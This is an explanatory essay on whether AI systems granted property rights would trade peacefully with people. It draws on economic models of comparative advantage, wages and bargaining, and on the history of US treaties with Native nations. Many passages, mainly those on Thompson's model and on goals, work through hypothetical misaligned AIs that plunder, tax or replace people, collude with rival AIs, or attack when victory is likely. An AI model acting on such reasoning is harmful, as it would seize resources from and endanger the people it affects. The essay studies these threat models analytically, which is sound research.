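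Legislators in 12 states have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI systems legal personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but AI Frontiers did not list Oklahoma among the states with such a law in September. Missouri's *HB 1769* would deny AI systems "any form of legal personhood". An Ohio bill would bar them from owning property, managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. Such a law would rule out most of what Salib and Goldstein propose.

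The bills' supporters worry more that companies might use AI to escape responsibility than that AI systems might be misaligned. Cody Maynard, who sponsored the Oklahoma bill, gave the example of a company that blames a car accident on its self-driving software (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). He said AI should have no more rights than a hammer. The concern is reasonable, since a company could assign its riskiest work to an AI system that owned too little to compensate victims. But a law could let an AI system own property and still hold the company liable for harm, much as an employer can be liable for what its employees do.

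Others fear that courts might recognise AI personhood without a legislative vote. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects some form of recognition eventually, partly because law develops by analogy and corporations already have rights. Salib and Goldstein also use the analogy with corporations to support their proposal. According to AI Frontiers, the state bans mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood, since AI systems had no rights for the bans to remove.

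The bans may be difficult to reverse. The Regulatory Review notes that none of them has an expiry date or requires legislators to reconsider as the science develops. It suggests that Oklahoma could have set its ban to expire after ten years unless legislators renewed it. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal rights organisation, has challenged Utah's law in court, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026.

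An AI system might get around the bans by running a corporation, which is a legal person and can own property and sign contracts. According to AI Frontiers, the existing statutes do not settle whether an AI system could do this. But the shareholders could still take the profits or replace the system, so it would have no more security than an AI system that works for any other company.

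## What a much less capable party can still offer in trade

An AI system with property and contract rights has a reason to keep the peace only if people have something it wants to buy. At first people would have plenty to sell, because they own all the computers. But as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, sales of existing resources end once those resources have gone to whoever values them most. After that, people would have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI systems will eventually do every job the systems care about more efficiently than people do, but argue that trade could still continue.

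### Comparative advantage

Suppose an AI system with one unit of computing can complete 100 designs or 50 repairs in a day, and a person can complete 1 design or 5 repairs. The AI is better at both tasks, but it gives up 2 designs for every repair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Economists call what a producer gives up its opportunity cost. The producer with the lower opportunity cost for a task has a comparative advantage in it, as the person does here in repairs.

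If the person trades her 5 repairs for one design each, she ends the day with 5 designs instead of the 1 she could have made herself. The AI gives up 5 designs, but doing the repairs itself would have meant giving up 10, so it gains 5. Any rate between 0.2 and 2 designs per repair leaves both better off.

The AI can become far more capable without ending this trade. If it were ten times as productive at both tasks, it would still give up 2 designs for each repair it made, and buying 5 repairs from the person would still save it 5 designs. But if it became ten times better at repairs alone, it would give up only a fifth of a design per repair, the same as the person does, and neither would gain from trading.

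### Trading, taking and upkeep

David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage proves that trading is better than each side producing on its own, but not that it is better than taking what the other side has. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory assumes each side owns itself and can refuse to deal. A dictator who had conquered a trading partner would still want to divide the work efficiently, but the conquered people might get nothing for their share.

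The theory also assumes that the person survives, but she needs land and energy to live. If machines could use these to produce 15 designs a day, the AI would gain 15 designs by taking them and only 5 by trading with her. Lowering her price would not solve this, because even if she sold all 5 repairs for one design, the least she would accept, the AI would gain only 9. If it forced her to do the repairs for nothing, it would still gain only 10, so an AI that cared only about designs would have no reason to keep her alive.

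If the AI gains 5 designs from trade and machines could make only 3 with her land and energy, it does better to trade. If the AI then became ten times as productive at everything, including its use of land and energy, it would still gain 5 designs from trade but could gain 30 by taking her resources. Greater capability can therefore make taking more attractive without making trade any less valuable.

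*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives a more extreme example, in which a person uses 10,000 joules to make one cat video and an AI could make 500 videos with the same energy. The post claims that the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That is true only if the AI would lose almost nothing by failing. Trade saves the AI 10 joules per video, so if an attempt ended all trade, the AI would need at least a one in 1,000 chance of success, which is still very low.

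### Whether chips or energy run short first

The economist Noah Smith defended the more hopeful view in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024, reposted with clarifications in 2026). A busy lawyer hires someone to prepare her taxes because her own time is limited. An AI system can copy itself, so its time is not limited in the same way, but each copy needs computer chips. People do not need chips to live or work. As long as chips are their scarcest resource, AI systems gain by leaving some tasks to people and using the chips for more valuable work.

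Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible. It could maintain its own servers better than people could, but doing so would take computing power away from the search. It might therefore offer people something, such as a vaccine formula, in exchange for maintaining the servers. Because there are infinitely many primes, it would always have a better use for its chips than maintenance.

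The argument fails if the AI's limiting resource is energy, which people also need. An AI that could maintain its servers with less energy than a human worker needs to stay alive would rather do the work itself. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

Smith also thinks the danger is that AI will use up the land and energy people need. He doubts that energy will become the only limit, because turning it into computing power is difficult and expensive. He cites Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. This is weak evidence that chips will stay scarce, since a more expensive factory may also produce far more computing power, and total computing power has grown enormously despite rising factory costs.

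Even when chips are scarce, an AI may not gain from hiring a person. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that an AI could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. In the repair example, if the AI used enough computing to make 6 designs on instructing and checking the worker, it would lose 1 design a day at the agreed price. If it used more than 9 designs' worth, no price would suit both sides. The reply adds that people may waste valuable materials or do dangerous work badly. Patients would not choose a human surgeon, however cheap, if an AI surgeon were much more likely to save them.

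### Horses, sunlight and ants

Horses, once essential for transport, could still pull things after cars arrived, but the world now has about 40% fewer horses than in 1890, and Europe about 90% fewer. Smith explains that food for horses became cheaper, but city land and the time people spent caring for them became too valuable. A horse could still do useful work, but often not enough to cover the cost of keeping it.

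Unlike horses, people can own land, sign contracts and refuse to work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that the theory of comparative advantage never applied to horses, because horses did not choose to trade with their owners. This defends the theory, but it is reassuring only if AI systems respect people's property and freedom to refuse.

An AI system might also replace people with better trading partners. It could use the land and energy that support a person to run a robot that does more repairs and needs no payment. The person may keep her job for the reason Smith gives if the robot needs scarce chips, but that reason no longer protects her if it needs few chips.

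#### The sunlight that reaches Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system has many other resources, as some people expect. Being rich, he replies, does not make anyone generous. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, and he compares asking a superintelligence that could capture all of it to spare Earth's share to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

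Offering something in trade may not help a much less capable party. The billionaire Bernard Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if he valued it that much and couldn't get one for less elsewhere. A superintelligence would likewise compare what people could make for it using Earth's sunlight with what its own machines could make using the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if what people made were worth more to it.

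The conclusion also assumes that the AI always wants more energy. Yudkowsky argues that companies will keep building more ambitious systems because an easygoing one is less profitable. A further assumption is that the AI can take the sunlight with almost no difficulty. If Earth's share is worth so little to the AI, even a slight difficulty in taking it could be enough to protect people. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would keep everyone alive, which an AI that cared about people even slightly could easily spare. But people would then survive because of its goodwill, not because of anything they had sold it.

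#### Why people do not trade with ants

Others dismiss the idea of trade with a superintelligence because people do not trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that ants could clean inside pipes, chase away other insects or repair small cracks, so weakness or uselessness does not explain the lack of trade. She estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of food a day and could clean a small cafeteria's floor for about $5, whereas a human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour.

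In her view, people can't trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or promise to pay them, and because ants may lack the memory to keep an agreement. AI systems can talk to people. The two sides would not need to share every concept to trade, because even an offer to spare the ants if they left the house would benefit both people and ants.

Critics reply that a common language would not be enough for trade. An ant could not spy on a naval base because it would not understand what to look for, and people might not understand the jobs a superintelligence needed done either. Ants are also useful partly because people cannot build reliable robots that small, but a superintelligence could probably build machines to replace human workers. Grace accepts that AI may eventually do everything people can, but thinks it could become very powerful long before then and still have many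 small uses for people.

Communication also does not stop the stronger side from taking what it wants. Europeans and Native Americans traded furs, deerskins and land on a large scale, but the Europeans also took much land by force. An agreement to move out of the way is usually a single sale, so the buyer has little reason to protect the seller afterwards unless the seller has something else to offer.

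### What people would earn if machines could do all work

Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* connects the argument about ants to a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that computers can do all valuable work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or food. Machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. In the earlier example, as the AI's computing grew, it would produce more designs and need more repairs, but people could supply only a fixed number. The AI would then have to make some repairs itself instead of leaving them all to people.

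If all work is a bottleneck, total output Y eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the world's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output of one unit of computing. People earn A × H and the owners of computers earn A × Q. The table sets the income of all workers at 100.

| Computing power, as a multiple of H | Workers' income | Computer owners' income | Workers' share of the total |
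|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 9 | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

In the table, workers' share of the total shrinks towards zero, although they do not become poorer. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of computing settles at a fixed level, which caps wages. This conflicts with Smith's claim that the opportunity cost of AI rises without limit as AI becomes more abundant.

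Some work, such as hospitality or live performance, may be left entirely to people. But its wages are lower than the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker, because otherwise machines would take it over.

The formula also implies that computer owners earn A × Q whether or not people work, because people are paid exactly what they add to output. An AI system that owned its computers would therefore lose no income if people disappeared, which weakens its incentive for peace. In the repair example, competition for workers would raise the price of a repair to 2 designs, the number the AI gives up when it does a repair itself. The person would then earn 10 designs a day, and the AI would gain nothing by hiring her. If the AI had enough bargaining power to hold wages down, it would gain more from trade and have more reason to protect its workers, but those workers would be poorer.

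#### Whether total wages would fall

Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI arrived. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much as they used to. If their wages in the AI economy added up to less than the value of that output, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if a competitive economy already uses its workers as well as it can.

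This proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with AI for it, and wages could fall. Restrepo thinks the possible loss is limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy. He adds that wages and income from land together would still rise, though that would not help a worker who owns no land.

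The result also concerns total wages, so some workers could lose even if the total rose. If a shortage of computing power limits automation, wages change gradually. If computers are plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate a job, one discovery can suddenly cut the pay of everyone who does it.

Wages could keep rising if AI also did scientific research. In that version of the model, if computing power grows by 20% a year and ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 1), output eventually grows by 40% a year and wages by 20%. Workers would get much richer, but their share of income would still fall towards zero.

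The economy may be far from that point. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. If replacing a worker took as much computing as a brain does, the world's computers could replace between 1,000 and 100,000 workers. But the estimate for computers dates from 2023, and an AI system may need much less computing than a brain to do the same job.

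#### Other models

*The Future of Work and Capital* (2025) argues that AI's effect on human workers depends on how easily employers can substitute AI for human labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the two kinds of labour complement each other, and more AI makes people more productive. If σ is above 1, the paper predicts that human wages will fall relative to AI wages.

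In the standard version of this formula, however, AI labour always becomes cheaper relative to human labour as it becomes more plentiful. When σ is above 1, AI labour's total income still rises relative to people's. If σ is 2, a hundredfold increase in AI labour raises its relative income tenfold. People could receive a much smaller share of income even as their pay increased.

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) assumes that AI labour first complements human labour and later replaces it. Wages therefore rise at first, then stagnate or collapse as AI capital grows. Smith describes an earlier model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which the change is abrupt. Wages fall sharply, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do.

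*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) reaches the more unusual conclusion that profits also tend to zero as machines replace nearly all workers. It assumes that AI passes on value but never creates any, so profits must come from human labour. Few economists accept this premise. The model also gives no reason to think an AI system pursuing its own goals would want human workers, since such a system could value what its machines produced even if no one made a profit.

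### A wage that people can live on

*Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage does not determine how many jobs there will be or what they will pay. In the repair example, a worker earning the highest possible wage would get 10 designs a day. If machines could make 15 designs a day with the land and energy she needs, the owner of those resources could charge her up to 15 for them. She could not live on her wage, even though it was positive. If she owned the land and energy, she could stay on the land and keep her earnings, as long as others respected her property.

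Markets have sometimes directed scarce resources away from the people living nearby. Smith notes that farming businesses take most of the Colorado River's water, which has sometimes left households short. He adds that cash crops are thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. To prevent something similar with AI, he suggests limiting how much land and energy data centres can use, or taxing the owners of AI.

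*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that Smith is then relying on politics, not economics, to keep people alive. Smith also assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists as a danger that AI systems could demand to own their means of production. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would let them own it. People who could not live on their wages would then depend on their own property, or on a government able to tax AI systems that might be much more capable than the government itself.

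## When one party is strong enough to take what it wants

A government too weak to tax an AI system would probably also be too weak to punish it for theft. The economist Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, argues that such a system might still stop short of ruining people. He imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips and which places no value on people's welfare. It needs zinc, which people own. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time and works out what the AI would do.

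### When people can punish theft

The AI can either buy zinc at the market price or steal it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it by taking the zinc back and imposing a penalty, such as cutting its electricity or computing power. Suppose the AI gains 3 by buying and 5 by getting away with theft, but loses 2 if people punish it. It will buy the zinc if it expects punishment and steal it otherwise.

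The threat to punish theft is believable only if people would lose less by punishing it than by letting it stand. Suppose they lose 4 if they let a theft stand and 1 if they punish it. They will punish, so the AI buys what it wants instead of stealing it. If they would lose 6 by punishing, they would accept the theft, so the AI steals.

This analysis treats each theft separately, so small thefts go unpunished. If people lose 0.5 from each theft and would lose 1 by punishing it, they never punish, and they lose 500 over a thousand thefts. A government could prevent this by punishing small thefts at a loss to deter later ones, much as courts do with shoplifters. Thompson expects people to tolerate some theft because perfect enforcement would be too expensive.

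He also assumes that the AI cannot disable the people who would punish it, as a decisive attack would.

### When people can leave

Thompson next supposes that the AI is too strong for any government to punish, but that equally strong AI systems control the neighbouring areas. People cannot stop the local AI from taking their zinc, but they can move some of their production to a rival's territory. The AI can respond by skimming, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay.

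Suppose people make 100 units of zinc a year. The AI can seize all 100 once, after which many people leave and it gets only 20 a year. Or it can skim 40 a year for as long as it likes. Thompson's condition has the same form as the threshold for honest trade, so the AI skims if its discount factor δ is at least

(100 − 40)/(100 − 20) = 0.75

It never pays for the zinc, because Thompson assumes that even the reduced takings after people leave are worth more to it than buying.

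How well this protects people depends on what they can take with them. They can take their skills, but not mines or farmland. If the AI would still get 50 a year after people left, skimming 40 would never be its best choice, however patient it was. It would either seize everything or skim more, perhaps 60 a year, if people would accept that rather than move.

People also need somewhere better to go, since a rival that plundered newcomers would offer no escape. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc, is more benevolent or is better at collecting zinc.

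### A patient ruler

Even if people have nowhere to go, Thompson thinks the AI may hold back, for a reason he takes from the economist Mancur Olson. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), Olson compared rulers with bandits. A roving bandit takes everything, because another bandit would take whatever he left. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps the others out does better by taking a regular share, because people produce more when they can keep some of what they produce. Olson called the ruler's stake in its subjects' prosperity an encompassing interest.

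Suppose people would make 200 units of zinc a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax reduces output by 2 units. A 50% tax lowers output to 100 units and gives the ruler 50, the most any rate can raise. An 80% tax would raise only 32, because people would make 40 units.

If the ruler instead seized all 100 units in one year, people would then produce little more than they needed, and the ruler would get perhaps 20 a year. It therefore taxes people rather than seizing everything if δ is at least (100 − 50)/(100 − 20), or 0.625.

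Raiders sometimes show similar restraint. The blog post *Hampton Sides sheds light on Mancur* (2008) describes how Navajo raiders left their Pueblo and Mexican neighbours enough breeding stock to rebuild their herds. It suggests that when a few raiders compete, the most profitable share to take is between what a roving bandit would take and what a settled one would.

In these examples, competition makes the AI take less, but it also raises the patience needed from 0.625 to 0.75, because smaller regular takings are easier to give up for one large haul.

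Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. But δ also depends on the chance that dealings will end. An AI that expected a rival to seize its territory next year would have reason to plunder the territory first, no matter how long the AI could last.

He adds that the AI might commit to a fixed tax or to fair procedures, because people invest more when they expect to keep the proceeds. Nobody could enforce that promise, so the AI would have reason to keep it only while the extra income it expected was worth more than what it could seize at once.

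### When people withhold what they make

Thompson then considers an AI that gets only one chance to take from people and has no stake in what they produce later. This might happen if many AI systems each had only weak control over the same territory. His model draws on Peter Leeson's work on west central Africa before colonial rule, where producers traded with stronger middlemen who could easily have robbed them, and protected themselves by having little worth stealing.

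People move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI takes it. If they produce only what they need, the AI can steal the little there is, ignore them, or pay in advance for zinc they will make later. If they break their promise, the AI recovers what it can by force.

Suppose the AI would gain 10 from buying zinc from people if the zinc arrived immediately, and 6 from ignoring people and doing something else. It pays in advance if it values a later payoff at 60% or more of the same payoff today. Otherwise it leaves people alone, and they remain poor.

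Thompson calls this the bleakest situation and says that people's welfare worsens at each step, but his own payoffs do not fit that ranking. People paid in advance get the full value of trade, while those under a patient ruler lose part of their output and get nothing for it.

The argument also leaves out other ways the AI could use its strength. If it can wait for people to make the zinc they owe, it could instead hold them captive and force them to make it without pay. It could also pay them and then take the payment back when it collected the zinc, unless they had already used the payment up, as they would with food or medical treatment.

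Refusing to produce protects only goods that do not exist yet. Zinc ore is already in the ground, and an AI with its own machines could mine it without human help.

### Replacing people with machines

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted. In his view, great power and misaligned goals are therefore not enough to cause a catastrophe.

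However, the AI in his model cannot replace people. Suppose people pay the ruler 50 units a year in taxes, and machines could produce 60 units a year on the same land. The machines cost 140 units to build and start producing the following year. The ruler also seizes the 100 units that people have just made. The table shows what each plan is worth to the ruler today.

| Ruler's discount factor δ | Plunder people | Tax people | Replace people |
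|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 180 | 250 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 480 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The ruler plunders if its δ is below 0.625, taxes if it is between 0.625 and 0.9, and replaces people if it is above 0.9. A very patient ruler gives little weight to the one-time cost of the machines compared with the extra 10 units in every later year. If Thompson is right that a superintelligence would be extremely patient, its patience would make people less safe in this example.

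Cheaper machines shrink the range of δ in which people are safe. If machines cost less than about 67, the ruler does better by plundering or replacing people, whatever the value of δ. But if machines would yield less than 50 a year, a very patient ruler would keep people and tax them.

Thompson's three conditions are therefore incomplete. A far-sighted ruler could also destroy people if it had a better use for their land and energy. Comparative advantage, which he mentions as a reason people's work would stay valuable, does not rule this out.

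He also discusses an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them by accident, for example through pollution. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would have more reason to do so if the harm were greater. But they would not have any more to pay with. An AI that needed nothing from them might not value the payment, and if it did, it could seize what they offered. It could also threaten new kinds of harm to get paid for not causing them.

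*Hampton Sides sheds light on Mancur* criticises applying Coase's reasoning to bargains made under threat of force. The Navajo had no central leaders who could make a binding treaty, and attacks and reprisals continued.

### Would rival superintelligences compete?

Being able to move to a rival helps people only if the rivals compete for them. Thompson accepts that AI systems might collude instead, which would leave people trapped. Experiments with AI sellers suggest that collusion is a real possibility when there are few rivals.

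Suppose two rulers each collect 50 a year in taxes and agree not to admit each other's subjects. If one broke the agreement and offered a tax of 45, it could attract everyone and collect 90 for a year. Competition would then cut each ruler's income to 10. The agreement lasts if

δ ≥ (90 − 50)/(90 − 10) = 0.5

In these examples, any ruler patient enough to tax people instead of plundering them is also patient enough to collude. Collusion is harder with more rulers. With ten, a ruler that broke the agreement could collect 450 for a year, and the patience needed to collude rises to about 0.91. But if the rulers were copies of one system and shared one goal, they would have no reason to compete, however many there were.

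Rivals might also fight over territory. A ruler that expected to lose an area would have no reason to preserve what it left behind, so the people there could suffer even if every ruler was patient.

#### An AI that cannot control its helpers

*Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), by the economist Joshua Gans, describes another reason an AI might hold back. As Thompson summarises it, an AI that wanted all the world's resources for paperclips would have to delegate acquiring them to other AI systems, which it might be unable to control, just as people might be unable to control it.

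Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources and could raise this to 150 by creating a helper built to seize more. If the helper turns on it, the AI loses everything. The AI should expect to gain from creating the helper only if it thinks the helper is at least 67% likely to stay loyal.

This would restrain the AI only until it learned to control its helpers. It might also avoid the problem by using copies of itself, if it was sure they shared its goal. Thompson considers the harder case, in which the AI is strong enough to control any system it creates.

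### Is life under a rational autocrat peace?

Thompson describes the patient ruler's tax as a kind of theft, because people get nothing in return. It is predation repeated every year, though short of a decisive attack. In the example with a 50% tax, people could have made 200 units but make only 100, because the tax gives them less reason to work. The ruler takes 50 of those units and people keep the other 50.

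Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. An AI that owned people would want them to stay productive, so it might give them food, health care and education. He thinks this self-interest would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. But it would not protect them from cruelty that increased output, such as harsh punishment for slow work. It would also give the AI no reason to support anyone too old or ill to produce more than they cost.

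A ruler of this kind would also have reason to keep people weak. Education and better tools might raise their output, but could also help them resist or escape. The arrangement could last a long time without war, but people would have no secure claim to anything. If a new machine made them unprofitable, the ruler would no longer have a reason to keep them alive.

This differs from the peace that Salib and Goldstein hope for, in which people and AI systems own property and either side can refuse a bad bargain. Thompson's argument offers a possible limit on how badly a much stronger AI would treat people, but gives little support to the idea that both sides would gain from living together.

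### How much power is too much

Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on how powerful the AI system is. People can shut down or retrain a weak system without much danger. Their proposal for private law rights is mainly for moderately powerful systems, which could not be sure of winning a fight. A highly powerful system could defeat people with little loss to itself. Salib and Goldstein argue that even a very capable system would still gain from cooperation unless conflict would do it almost no harm and its resources were almost unlimited.

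But an AI that gains from cooperation can still gain more from force. The ruler in the earlier example has a limited amount of land and earns 50 a year from the people on it, but could earn 60 by replacing them. Limited resources give an AI a reason to take what it lacks as well as a reason to trade for it. An AI could therefore prefer conflict long before it reached the extreme that Salib and Goldstein describe.

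#### Modest and ambitious goals

In *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* (2010), Carl Shulman also framed the choice between cooperating and attacking as a comparison of expected payoffs.

The result depends on what the AI wants as well as how strong it is. Suppose cooperation would give it 1% of the world's resources for certain, while an attack would have a 50% chance of winning everything and would otherwise leave it with nothing. If the AI values every unit of resources equally, attacking is worth 50 times as much as cooperating.

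If the AI can achieve 90% of what it wants with the first 1% of resources, however, cooperation is worth 0.9 and an attack only 0.5. An AI with modest goals would therefore keep the peace where a more ambitious one would attack. But it would attack too if its chance of victory rose above 90%, so modest goals protect people best when people keep some chance of defeating an attack.

#### When taking is cheaper than buying

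An AI might also harm people without having any interest in them. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled a world of regions containing resources. The AI may not care what happens in one region, such as the one where people live. But if it can extract resources there and use them for its goals elsewhere, it generally has reason to do so.

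An AI that wants people's resources would buy them if that cost less than taking them, so the cost of taking them limits the price that people can charge. If an AI could seize a mine at a cost of 10, the owners could not sell it to the AI for more than 10, even if it was worth 1,000 to them. As the AI becomes stronger, seizure becomes cheaper and the highest price it will pay falls. People may therefore lose most of the value of their property through sales that look voluntary, before any fighting starts.

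### Treaties and wars in North America

The United States acquired Native American land partly through treaties and partly by force, while it grew far stronger. Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, used this history to study when a party that wants land will negotiate for it rather than fight.

The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains their theory that the choice between fighting and negotiating depends on the relative costs of each. Better weapons lower the cost of fighting, which makes it more likely. Clear land rights lower the cost of negotiating, because the buyer knows who can sell the land and can expect others to respect the sale.

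From 1790 to 1840, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade, according to a summary by the journalist John Tierney quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties. After the army expanded during the Civil War, battles became much more frequent and treaties stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?*, a short account of the article, dates the end of the mostly peaceful period to about 1830.

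The United States ratified about 368 treaties with Native American nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. The treaties involved payments, and Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* reports that by the twentieth century some $800 million had gone to pay for Native American land.

#### Who paid for the fighting

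Anderson and McChesney attribute much of the change to the rise of a standing army. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to the settlers, its owners will sell it for 40, and seizing it would cost 70 in lives, time and equipment. The settlers gain 60 by buying and only 30 by fighting, so they buy. If the army bears 60 of the 70, the settlers gain 90 from a seizure, so they press for war, although the country as a whole would be better off if they bought the land.

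The army also created a class of soldiers who could gain promotions and larger budgets by going to war. A similar problem could arise if a company used an AI agent to take something from a rival while its insurers or the public bore most of the cost of retaliation.

These accounts differ on when the standing army became important. Tierney dates this to the Mexican War of the 1840s, while The American Conservative and the Independent Institute emphasise the years after the Civil War. The regular army was much larger after the Civil War than it had been in the 1830s.

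Other things also changed as the frontier moved west. Many eastern nations farmed and had land rights that their neighbours recognised. Nations on the Plains followed the bison, which made it harder to establish or defend a claim to a particular piece of land. The growing number of settlers also increased the demand for land. The counts of treaties and battles cannot show how much of the violence each change caused.

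#### Harsher terms before more battles

Treaties are also a poor measure of peace if the weaker side has little choice about signing them. In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, Spirling (2014) summarises his study of about 600 treaties and similar agreements from 1784 to 1911. He compared their wording by computer and placed them on a scale of how harsh they were for the Native nations that signed them.

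Treaty terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the nations it dealt with. Spirling found little change in 1871, which many historians treat as a turning point. Treaties still greatly outnumbered battles in the 1820s. The army was still small, so a larger standing army cannot explain the harsher terms. The stronger party seems to have used its power first to demand better terms and only later to fight more often.

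*The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) also concluded that the government used its superior military strength to lower the prices it paid for land. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains adds that many Native nations had almost no choice but to sell, and that officials often got their consent through fraud and duress. It gives the Lakotas' surrender of the Black Hills in 1877 as an example.

A signed treaty did not guarantee payment either. In 1851, the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres to the government for $1,410,000, or about six cents an acre, according to the Independent Institute. The government usually charged settlers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. It then failed to pay the Santee what it had promised. When their crops failed in 1862, they tried to take the land back by force and lost within about a month.

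#### What the history suggests about Thompson's model

Native nations had more bargaining power while European empires competed with the United States for influence in North America. A nation that disliked American terms could seek an alliance with Britain, for example. This option, which resembled turning to a rival ruler in Thompson's model, largely disappeared after the War of 1812.

The United States also expected to last a long time, but it did not behave like Olson's settled bandit. Settlers could farm the land themselves, so they gained more by removing its inhabitants than by taxing their output. This case is closer to the example in which a patient ruler replaces people with machines.

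The fur trade gave Europeans and Americans a stronger reason to keep the peace. They relied on Native hunters and trappers for furs, and could not get furs simply by driving these suppliers away.
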